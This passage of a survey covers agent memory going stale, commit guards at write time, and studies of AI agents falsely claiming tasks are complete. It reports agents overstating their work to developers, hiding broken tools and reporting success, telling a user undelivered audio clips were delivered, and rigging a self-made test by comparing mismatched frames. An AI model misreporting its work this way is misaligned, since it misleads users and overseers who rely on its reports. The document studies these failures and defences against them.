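The label can also be false. In Kwon's test, the words "system of record" were part of the stored text, where anyone who could write to the memory could have put them. A program should therefore assign the label based on the channel the information came through, rather than copy it from the content. Even then, the label on a message from Bob's account shows only which account sent it.

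Provenance is most useful when an agent wants to check a claim, because it shows which sources are independent. If an agent believes the laptop is on the sofa only because of Bob's message, a note that another agent copied from that message is not further evidence, but looking at the sofa would provide some.

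## Observations that have gone out of date

If a robot saw the laptop on the sofa this morning, somebody may have moved it since. Unlike an invention, a stale belief was supported by the agent's observations when it formed, but it may no longer be true because the world can have changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that repays the user's friend for dinner. The user supplies a phone number, and the assistant looks up whose number it is, pays that person and stores the result. Later the number passes to someone else, and nobody tells the assistant. When the user makes the same request again, the assistant uses its stored result instead of looking up the number, and the money goes to the wrong person.

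A stale belief about where a laptop is may still be true, because most laptops stay where they are for a while. But the agent has less reason to be sure of it than it had at first.

An agent's observations can go out of date between sessions, or in the few seconds it takes to decide how to act on them. Between sessions, the agent has time to check its old notes but may have thousands of them. Within a task, it has only a few observations to check, but even a fresh check can be out of date by the time it acts.

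### How fast trust in a sighting should fall

An anchor's life value falls only when the robot looks for an object and fails to find it, so after a week away from the kitchen, the robot would trust its map as much as on the day it left. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) solves this problem with the persistence filter. The filter works like a belief state with two possibilities, present and gone, and "present" becomes less likely as time passes, even without new observations.

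The filter needs a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that an object still in place will disappear. If λ is constant, the probability that the object stays longer than t is S(t) = e^(−λt), and the average stay is 1/λ. Suppose mugs in an office kitchen stay in place for four hours on average, so λ is 0.25 per hour. A mug the robot saw two hours ago is still there with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The probability falls to 50% after 2 hours 46 minutes and to 14% after eight hours.

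A second look changes the probability that the mug is still there. Suppose the robot's detector misses 20% of the mugs that are there and reports a mug in 1% of the places that have none. If the robot returns after two hours and detects the mug, the probability rises from 61% to 99%. If it detects nothing, the probability drops to 24%. The hazard rate can also vary with time. Rosen and colleagues mention an office that closes overnight, where the rate would be zero until morning, so the probability that an object seen at closing time is still there would not fall during those hours.

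In simulations, Rosen and colleagues compared the filter with a method that treats the latest detection as certain, much as an agent with a plain list of facts does. The simpler method had a lower average error when the detector was accurate and the robot seldom returned, because the filter lost confidence in objects that were still there. But the filter was much better at deciding which objects to delete from the map.

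If all mugs share one constant rate, a mug that hasn't moved for months gets the same 61% as one people use every day. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) therefore estimates a rate for each object. Its system, HiPer, starts from records of objects with a similar appearance and size, then adjusts the rate as it sees the object stay or move. Across 120 simulated sequences of eight visits, HiPer made 801 confident errors, while a persistence filter with a single rate made 1,558.

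The robot also needs a threshold for deleting an object. When Canh and colleagues raised it from 20% to 50%, outdated entries fell from 13.7% to 1.9%, but premature deletions rose from 4.5% to 8.5%.

HiPer did worse than the single rate on a small set of real robot visits to five rooms, where the objects moved between nearly every pair of visits. Knowing how long similar objects had stayed elsewhere helped little there. Even in simulation, giving the filter each object's true rate barely improved its ranking of which objects would leave, because the next departure was largely random. A robot can't determine from a rate whether a particular mug has gone, but it can use the rate to decide when another look is worthwhile. *PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the age of the last observation as one factor in choosing which furniture a service robot should inspect.

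The original filter also assumes that an object never returns once it has gone, but objects such as mugs can return. *Perpetua* (2025) adds a second filter for objects that come back, and *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) uses such estimates to predict where an object will be next.

### Returning to an object's old place

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents in simulated homes act on an object's latest known state. In 1,052 of its 2,554 tasks, the agent receives a long history in which an object moves or changes. In one task, a book goes from a bed to a box and then to a desk, so an agent that later looks for it on the bed is using an outdated location.

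The table gives results for these tasks. The error rate is roughly the share of memory-dependent decisions in which the agent acted on outdated information.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with EMem, the researchers' own memory system | 58.1% | 35.0% |
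| GPT-5.4-mini with TeleMem, another memory system | 72.0% | 17.2% |

These histories include the object's new location, so the agents already had the evidence they needed. Going back to the bed is therefore closer to observational neglect than to a mistake about an unobserved change. A persistence filter wouldn't help, but a memory that replaces the old location with the new one does. EMem works this way, and it completed 58.1% of these tasks with its record of object locations and 46.1% without it.

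GPT-5.4-mini's average success across all four kinds of task fell from 36.6% to 26.2% when Liang and colleagues added as many earlier images as would fit. TeleMem's lead was narrow in scope, since it completed only 4.2% of the tasks that depended on remembering a failed action, such as trying a locked drawer.

### Changes that nobody announces

According to Ren and Zhang, an earlier benchmark, STALE, showed that language models often fail to adjust when a later remark in a conversation implies that something they remember has changed. Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld to study changes that, unlike those in STALE, leave no trace in anything the agent receives.

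StaleWorld has 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music, email, notes and files. An agent does each task six times and can keep notes from one run to the next. In the stable version, the data stay the same throughout. In the changed version, the researchers alter the database after the third run, which changes the correct answer or the correct target of an action. The agent gets the same instruction as before and no sign of the change.

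One study compared three agents built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first had no memory and started from scratch on every run. The second had ordinary memory, which retrieves the note that best matches the request. The third had Derivation-Certificate Memory, in which each note carries a certificate, a set of checks that a program reruns before the agent uses the note. The success rates below are for runs four to six of the 700 tasks in the main part of the benchmark. The last column counts actions on the wrong target, such as a payment to the wrong person, in 849 runs after a change.

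| Agent | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed | Wrong-target actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Ordinary memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
| Memory with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the change, so Ren and Zhang could separate its effect from the effect of practice. With ordinary memory, success in the changed version fell by 60.0 points between the first three runs and the last three. Success in the stable version rose by 4.8 points, so they put the effect of the change at −64.8 points.

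The size of this drop depends on the experiment's design. Every change altered the data that the answer or action depended on, so an agent that trusted its note was bound to be wrong. The agent submitted the outdated answer in all 1,260 runs where the ordinary memory held one. The 18.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often such agents fail in everyday use, when most notes are still correct, but it does show that this agent did not routinely check its notes. Stronger models might check without being told to, but Ren and Zhang tested only two mid-sized open models.

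Success rates alone also don't show how often an agent acts on the wrong target. On tasks that only required an action, agents with ordinary memory succeeded in 43.3% of runs after the change, compared with 40.6% for agents with certificates, but the agents with ordinary memory acted on the wrong target in 16.8% of their runs.

### Notes that carry their own checks

A certificate C is a list of questions about the world, with the answers they had when the agent wrote the note:

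C = {(f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)}

Each fⱼ is a query that reads data without changing anything, and vⱼ is the value it returned. Before the agent reuses the note in the current world Wₜ, the program runs every query again:

V(C, Wₜ) = 1 if fⱼ(Wₜ) = vⱼ for every j, and 0 otherwise

In the dinner example, the query looks up the phone number, and the stored value is the payee's email address. If the address has changed, V is 0 and the agent solves the task from scratch. The checks don't call the language model. A certificate covers whom to pay and how much, but not whether the payment has gone through, so the agent still has to make the payment.

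In the first run after the change, the program rejected all 537 certificates that had become invalid. None of the 4,615 notes it accepted over the whole test was outdated. When Ren and Zhang altered unrelated records in the same apps, it did not reject a good note in any of 3,271 checks.

These certificates were written by hand for each kind of task, which seriously limits their use. Ren and Zhang also had the language model write certificates for 87 tasks that had none, and it produced acceptable ones for 54. After the change, the agent succeeded in 55.9% of runs, about the same as with no memory (55.2%) and well above ordinary memory (36.8%), and it cost less than solving afresh. But in the first run after the change, 37 certificates should have failed, and 3 of them passed because the model had left out a condition.

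A hand-written certificate can also be incomplete. Suppose the note states that song A is the user's most-played song, with 90 plays, ahead of B with 80 and C with 70. To save work, the certificate covers only the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. Song D then jumps from 10 plays to 120. The list and the three stored counts are unchanged, so the note passes even though its answer is now wrong. "A is the most-played song" is partly a claim of absence, because it implies that no other song has more plays, and the certificate didn't cover the other songs' play counts. In 18 tests of this kind, the partial certificates caught none of the changes. Certificates that covered every song caught all 18, but needed 27.6 lookups on average instead of 8.8.

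The missing condition can also be several steps away. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that passed a security check because a model it uses had passed. The model's pass depended on a valid signing key. Much later, somebody mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library. The agent's note that the library passed was accurate, but it doesn't mention the key. In simulated histories like this, an agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that no longer passed because something earlier in the chain had failed.

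Their system, Tether, records what each verdict depends on when the agent stores it, and withdraws the verdict if anything in that chain fails. This cut the share to 0.3%. When the dependencies appeared in a different session from the verdicts, Tether missed some of them and the share rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Tether also needs somebody to report the revoked key or a check to reveal it, whereas a certificate can query the key directly if its author included that query.

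### Trusting, checking and solving afresh

An agent with an old note can trust it, check it, or ignore it and solve the task again. Let p be the chance that the relevant facts have changed, R the cost of using the note, K the cost of checking it, N the cost of solving the task afresh, and L the loss from a wrong result. If checks and fresh solutions are always right, the expected costs are:

- Trust: R + pL
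- Check: K + (1 − p)R + pN
- Solve afresh: N

Suppose using a note takes 10 units of effort, checking it takes 8, and solving the task from scratch takes 100. On the same scale, the harm to the user might be 100 for a wrong song title and 5,000 for a payment to the wrong person.

| Chance of a change | Trust (song) | Trust (payment) | Check | Solve afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 60 | 18.9 | 100 |
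| 5% | 15 | 260 | 22.5 | 100 |
| 95% | 105 | 4,760 | 103.5 | 100 |

At 1% and 5%, the agent should trust its note about the song and check its note about the payment. At 95%, checking is a waste, because the agent will almost certainly have to solve the task anyway.

The agent can calculate p with the persistence filter's formula. If records of this kind stay accurate for 30 days on average and the risk of a change is constant, the agent should start checking the payment note about 70 minutes after writing it, but can leave the song note unchecked for 48 days.

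Ren and Zhang measured work by counting lookups, model calls and text. When nothing had changed, each success took 87 units with certificates, 83 with ordinary memory and 207 with no memory. After a change, the figures were 163, 379 and 219. Compared with ordinary memory, checking added about 5% to the work when nothing had changed and saved more than half after a change. The saving disappears when a check needs as much data as the task. In a separate simulation, checking every input to a total took as much work as recalculating the total.

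A simpler policy is to discard every note after a fixed time. Ren and Zhang tried this on 49 tasks, each repeated ten times, with changes at irregular points. Agents that discarded notes after two, three or four runs succeeded in 66% to 70% of the runs after a change. The success rate was 89% for an agent whose certificates also showed it what had changed. Discarding notes after two runs also made the agent redo much of its work while its notes were still accurate.

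### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT in the 1980s, argued in his 1990 essay "Elephants Don't Play Chess" that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it often instead of maintaining a description that can go wrong.

The agent with no memory in StaleWorld comes closest to following this advice, and after a change it did far better than the agent with ordinary memory. That supports Brooks's warning about relying on a stored description. But when nothing had changed, it succeeded less often than both agents with memory, at more than twice the cost. The limit of 15 model calls per run was partly responsible, since most of its failures were unfinished tasks. A faster model or a larger budget would narrow the gap in success, but the agent would still have to do the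 extra work.

Memory with certificates did better than no memory in both versions. With certificates, the agent takes the facts from the world, as Brooks proposed, and uses the stored note to choose which few facts to check. This is only a rough test of his position, because his robots could sense their surroundings many times a second with very little effort and so had little reason to trust an old observation, whereas a language-model agent needs several calls to find the right record.

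### Between looking and clicking

Data in StaleWorld never changed during a run, so a note that passed its check was still good when the agent acted on it. Outside such a test, the world can change between the check and the action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Browser agents are especially likely to act on out-of-date observations because they may think for ten seconds between reading a page and clicking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites in *Atomicity for Agents*. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed when a price or another value changed in this way, and when something such as a one-time password expired.

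The agents differed when the layout changed, for instance when a pop-up covered the button. The seven that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever was now in that place. The three that selected a page element by its identifier avoided this mistake, but an identifier does not help when the button stays the same and the price beside it changes.

A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then added a program that records changes to the page's structure, text or layout while the agent is thinking. If it finds any just before the click, it cancels the click and alerts the user. They tested it on one agent that had failed in all 14 cases. With the program, the agent failed in none of them, over ten runs each, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

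The program still leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check of the page and the click. An attacker would find it hard to change the page within that gap, because they can't tell when the agent will finish reasoning. The program also stops the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement elsewhere on the page, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

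Closing the gap completely would require help from the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent send a condition with its click, such as "only if this button is the same one and the price is still $500". The browser would check the condition and click in one step, or refuse the click and let the agent read the page again. The browser could also briefly freeze the relevant part of the page while the agent acts.

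### Checks at the moment of writing

Databases already offer this kind of combined step. A program can send an instruction such as "publish this dataset if its validation status is still 'passed'", and the database tests the condition as it makes the change. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, call such a test a commit guard and compare three kinds. The first blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked, and the second blocks it if the record's version number has changed. The third tests the conditions that make the action safe.

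Suppose an agent reads version 17 of a dataset record, sees that the dataset has passed validation, and decides to publish it. Before the write, one of these changes happens:

| Change | Guard against any change | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails; the record becomes version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An auditor updates the record, which becomes version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
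| Another program logs a note elsewhere; the record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

In the second row, the agent's observation is out of date, but the action is as safe as before. A new version number shows that the record has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change matters.

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on 16 operations in a real database, with a second program making changes at the worst moment. None of the guards let through an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. When the change was harmless, the guard against any change blocked 100% of the writes, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none. With an ordinary check followed by a separate write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check, because the second program made its change between the check and the write.

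Like a certificate, the condition guard catches only the hazards that its list of conditions covers. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that weren't covered, the guard missed all five. A condition that depends on another record or an outside service is especially hard to include, because the database can't test it in the same step. If nobody is sure what makes an action safe, the version guard is the better choice for changes to the record itself, though it causes some needless retries.

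The version number should come from the program that served the record, not from the model. When the guard used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and the failed validation then changed the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. When the guard used the number the program had recorded, it let no unsafe writes through.

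## Claims that a task is complete

A commit guard can make a single write safe, but the user mostly wants to know whether the whole task is done. Agents usually finish with a completion claim, such as "Your refund has been processed" or just "Done". If the actual state shows the task isn't done, the claim is a false success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. The customer would try again after a crash or a refusal, but after this message they think the problem is solved.

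### What "done" covers

A task usually sets several conditions, and an agent that reports "done" is claiming that all of them hold. If each of ten conditions has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

Counting the steps that went well doesn't establish that a task is complete. A later step can undo an earlier one, as when a robot's arm knocks over a domino it has already stood up. Some conditions, such as leaving everything else alone, don't correspond to any step. And a step can succeed on the wrong object. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull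 request tracked a branch in the contributor's copy, so the pull request still showed conflicts.

An agent that says a task is done also implies that no requirement is unmet. To support that claim, it has to compare the end state with each requirement.

### Failing, admitting failure and finishing without noticing

Suppose a household robot has to turn on a lamp. Its attempt can end in six ways:

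| | The lamp is on | The lamp is off |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | Correct completion claim | False success |
| The agent reports failure | Mistaken admission of failure | Honest failure |
| The agent never reports | Finished without noticing | Ran out of time |

Many benchmarks give one score for success, which hides these differences. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a test called VIGIL to separate them. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. The agent sees only first-person images, receives no message about whether its actions worked, and has to end with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open". Each episode gets two scores:

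- W = 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ended with a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao both reached the goal and correctly reported completion in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by moving around. When models did report correctly, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal, so slow reporting alone does not explain the missing reports.

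Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the opposite problem. It made a false report in 69.9% of episodes and reached the goal in 25.2%. The small gap between its W and B, 4.1 points, is weak evidence of good reporting because the model reached few goals that it could have failed to report.

Neither VIGIL's scores nor counts of false success penalise a correct guess, and a guess has a fair chance of being correct in episodes where the only question is whether something is on or off.

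### Robot tasks that ended in front of a visible failure

The models in VIGIL are now several generations old, but newer ones also make false completion claims. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated robot tasks such as lining up dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The tests covered 13 interfaces for controlling the robot. Reaching the goal doesn't end an episode, so the agent has to decide when to declare the task complete. The agent can also give up or run out of time.

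| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another look (23 tasks) | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge caught (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The fresh judge was GPT-6 Astra, without access to the agent's transcript. It judged whether the task had succeeded from the instruction, a hint and the last camera images the agent received before claiming completion. Codex's judge was therefore the same model as the agent, looking at images the agent had already seen. The judge also accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

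These detection rates are for tasks where a judge can see the outcome. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose results are hard to see in a final image, such as a tune the robot has played, because the judge rejected many true claims about them. They also left out a seventh because neither agent ever succeeded at it.

An agent that declared a task complete "without another look" still had evidence, because the software returned new images after every reply that moved an arm. In one episode, Codex reported that "one blue domino fell during handling", yet it declared the task complete. The judge saw the same domino lying flat and concluded that the chain was broken.

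The share of failed episodes that end in a claim can be misleading on its own. With three of the interfaces, Claude Code made false claims in 27 of 38 failed episodes (71%) when it chose one action at a time, and in 19 of 22 (86%) when it could write short programs. The share rose, but the number of false claims fell because the agent failed less often.

Another robot benchmark found lower rates. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, gave agents 25 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. These are the failed attempts of its three best agents:

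| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own program | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| All failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |

GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15% of its failures in CodeActionBench, compared with 70.9% in RUIBench. The way an attempt ends may partly explain the gap. In CodeActionBench, the agent ends an attempt with a command that includes a yes-or-no field for success, and its instructions tell it to use the same command when it can't proceed. In RUIBench, using the "done" command counts as claiming success, and an agent needs a different command to admit failure. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, cameras and robots, and the 15% is based on only 20 failures. The attempts without a claim all hit a time or action limit, so it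 is unknown what the agents would have reported.

### Checks on grasps and placements

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent when a step has failed. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, using the robot's own sensors and cameras. The checks agreed with people on 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements in a labelled sample. Each version of the test had 60 episodes, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

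| | Task success | Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 73.3% | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| The agent hears about failed steps | 73.3% | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| The robot also retries them | 66.7% | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The share of failures with a false claim fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed, going from 14 to 13, and then to 15 when the robot retried failed steps. Task success dropped by only four episodes with retries, which could be chance.

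Success didn't rise, because detecting a failed grasp doesn't fix it. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp. The checks also can't detect when a task fails even though every step worked. A placement check can confirm that a domino is standing where the gripper released it, but not that the dominoes are close enough together for the whole row to fall. On a real robot, a program that Claude Code wrote placed three dominoes without checking the spacing, and the agent wrongly declared the task complete. When the agent controlled the robot step by step on the same layout, it took 27 replies instead of 5, and the chain toppled as it should.

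### False success in customer service

Advani measured false success in τ²-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the database. The 9,876 runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 1,730 of them failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message:

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
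|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The method counts phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" as honest failures. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with these labels 91.5% of the time. But the method also counts "shall I proceed?" as an honest failure, though the agent has admitted nothing. It could also label a run a false success when the agent truthfully reported completing one step of a task that failed at another step.

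In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can check the state independently. If the phone still has no signal, the customer can say so before the agent ends the conversation. This may explain the 3%, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because τ²-bench has only one such domain, which produced only 15 false successes. Something else about telecom tasks could be responsible, such as how readily agents hand them over to a person.

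False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its false successes, the model mostly reasoned that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

Advani found a higher rate, 75.8%, in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database. This avoids having to interpret messages. But the rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the agents tested ran on old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It also covers only failures in which the agent recorded a status, and excludes agent designs that record "success" whenever they finish.

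### Judges that trust a confident ending

Companies often have a language model read an agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts on τ²-bench, measuring the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. The best judge scored 64%, and a full description of the task's requirements didn't raise that. The judges mostly relied on tone, giving agents that ended confidently more credit than agents that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened.

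A simple classifier trained on labelled runs, which counts words and word pairs, scored about 83% on new tasks. On AppWorld, where it used the sequence of app commands, it scored 95%, compared with 54% for the best judge. However, the AppWorld test contained only failures, so it measured whether a program could tell false successes from honest failures, but not from real successes.

Advani also reports that if a company reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could therefore have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

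The classifier doesn't check the state of the database either. It learns which patterns tend to accompany false success, and these differ between settings. It scored at most about 70% when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdict on a fifth to a quarter of them.

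RUIBench's fresh judge did much better, probably because it had images of the end state and no confident message to read. It was also a newer model than any of Advani's judges. If a transcript contains no observation of the end state, a second reader can't find the failure any more than the agent could.

### What coding agents report to developers

Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real work conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). Unfaithful claims are a wider category than false success. They include claims that the agent's records don't support, even if they are true, and a report can contain one even if the task succeeded. The count may be too low, because some claims were not annotated and others had too little evidence to judge.

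To see what goes wrong, they looked at a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Many of the agents had done real work and cited a real check, but the check didn't cover the claim:

| What the agent reported | What its evidence showed |
|---|---|
| A plugin should now "start normally" | It started with a stand-in for the real program, and then hung when the user tried it |
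| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The health check was for the previous version |
| "All clean" after a code check | The agent had filtered the output down to a line saying that the check had run |

The 69% figure covers only mistakes that users noticed, so it may under-represent subtler ones. Users sent another 4.3 messages on average to deal with such a claim.

False claims that a task is complete are hard to catch with a rule such as "run a test before you report". *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed tasks of an agent program called openJiuwen. The agent finished with a report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In one task, which involved games console hardware, the agent had to invent its own standard for correct output. It got the number of mismatches down to zero by comparing frame 60 of its own model with frame 40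 of the hardware's output. It then reported a pixel-perfect picture, but the picture didn't match the grader's reference.

### Why agents claim success too early

The simplest explanation is that the agent misjudges the state, for instance through belief inertia. Qwen's reasoning in the customer-service runs fits this too.

Another possibility is that the agent claims success out of habit. Models have seen many transcripts that finish with a cheerful summary, and may have learned to end tasks the same way. In VIGIL, between 65% and 88% of each model's false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. This suggests habit, because an agent that never got closer to the lamp seems unlikely to have misjudged whether it was on. But Chen and colleagues point out that the agent could still have misread the scene, and their test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

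The fallen domino is a slightly better clue because Codex had noticed it, so at least its picture of the table was right. Either it misunderstood what the task required, or it ended the episode regardless. Its report mentioned the domino, so it wasn't hiding anything. Agents in other settings do hide problems. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which Guo and colleagues made tasks impossible with broken tools or missing files, and found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success.

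RUIBench's fresh judge doesn't settle the question because, unlike the agent, it lacked the transcript and was asked directly whether the task had succeeded. A better experiment would ask the agent the same question, with its transcript intact, just before it declares completion. If it answers "no" and declares completion anyway, it isn't misjudging the state. An experimenter could also keep the tasks fixed and change only how the agent ends an episode, to see whether the yes-or-no field in CodeActionBench helps.

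Training rewards could cause either habit or misjudgement. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool refused. In one run the agent apologised, while in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both agents later got permission and delivered them, and both runs earned full reward because the program that set the reward checked only the final state.

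In this one example, the reward ignored a false report but did not encourage it. All the recorded runs of this task earned full reward, and because the training method compares runs of the same task, these runs provided no training signal. Testing whether such rewards cause false claims of success would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a reward that also depends on the report.

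### A fresh look or an independent checker

A fresh look takes only one more call to the same model, with the task and the latest observations. If the judge's rates in RUIBench held for all 30 tasks, accepting only the claims it approved would reduce the share of false claims from 26% to about 10% for Claude Code, and from 22% to about 5% for Codex. The judge would also send back a few finished tasks. Bai and colleagues ran the judge only after the episodes had ended, so they don't know how often an agent would then fix the failure.

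A fresh judge that reviews only the agent's observations can't discover anything the agent never observed. If the agent hasn't opened the database since its last command, somebody has to check the database, and the fresh judge should then be able to make its own observations.

A checker can compare each claim in a written report with the agent's records. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra and told it what kinds of mismatch to look for. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's standard of evidence was sometimes too strict. In one case it rejected the claim that an install command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally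 creates that file. They were probably right by the standards of support used for expected effects, at least if nothing important depended on the file.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's report is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't be the only authority when a program can work out the state from trusted events. It also found that relying on such reports can stop good work. In one setup, a program ended a run if the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature completion claims ended only 1.6%.

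### Tests of the end state

A program can also test the end state directly and withhold the agent's claim until the test passes. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) did this for a storage service that keeps copies of files at several sites. Such a service may accept a command immediately but take a while to carry it out, so even an agent that checks right away may see an intermediate state.

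Before the agent starts, an operator sets a condition and a deadline, for example that the file at site B must have the expected number of bytes within 30 seconds. A separate program, which the agent can't influence, then checks every three seconds:

1. If the condition holds by the deadline, the program releases the agent's completion claim.
2. If it doesn't, the program works out from the records whether the agent or the service fell short. It then tells the agent to try again or waits for the service.
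3. If the condition still doesn't hold after a fixed number of attempts, the task ends as "unverified".

Some agents had given the site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the command and reported no problem, but the check at site B showed that the file never arrived.

Without this gate, 23 of 56 copying tasks missed the deadline even though the service was working normally. With the gate, all the tasks on a normally working service eventually finished, and later observations contradicted none of the claims the gate released. When Orzechowski and colleagues slowed the service down, the tasks that couldn't be confirmed ended as unverified.

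Like a commit guard, the gate checks only what is in its condition, so a file with the right number of bytes but the wrong contents would pass unless the operator added a checksum. The condition is easy to write for copying a file but hard to write for a task like "make this page easier to use". The operator should write it before the agent starts, because an agent that sets its own test can end up comparing frame 60 with frame 40.

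### Rewards for accurate reports

Instead of catching false claims one by one, developers could train models not to make them. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that its task is done. If the reward depends only on the final state, its expected reward is the same whatever it reports. Simply penalising false claims would go too far, because the safest policy would then be never to claim completion. With a bonus a for a correct claim and a penalty b for a false one, the agent should claim completion only if

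p > b / (a + b)

If the penalty for a false claim of completion is three times the bonus for a true one, the agent has to be more than 75% sure before making the claim. Such a reward also makes checking worthwhile. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 3, an agent that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 on average by claiming completion without checking. If it first made a check that settled whether the task was complete, it would gain 0.7 on average, minus any reward it gave up by checking.

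Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports about the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate report should get the best score for reporting, because agents could otherwise learn to avoid false claims by claiming nothing.

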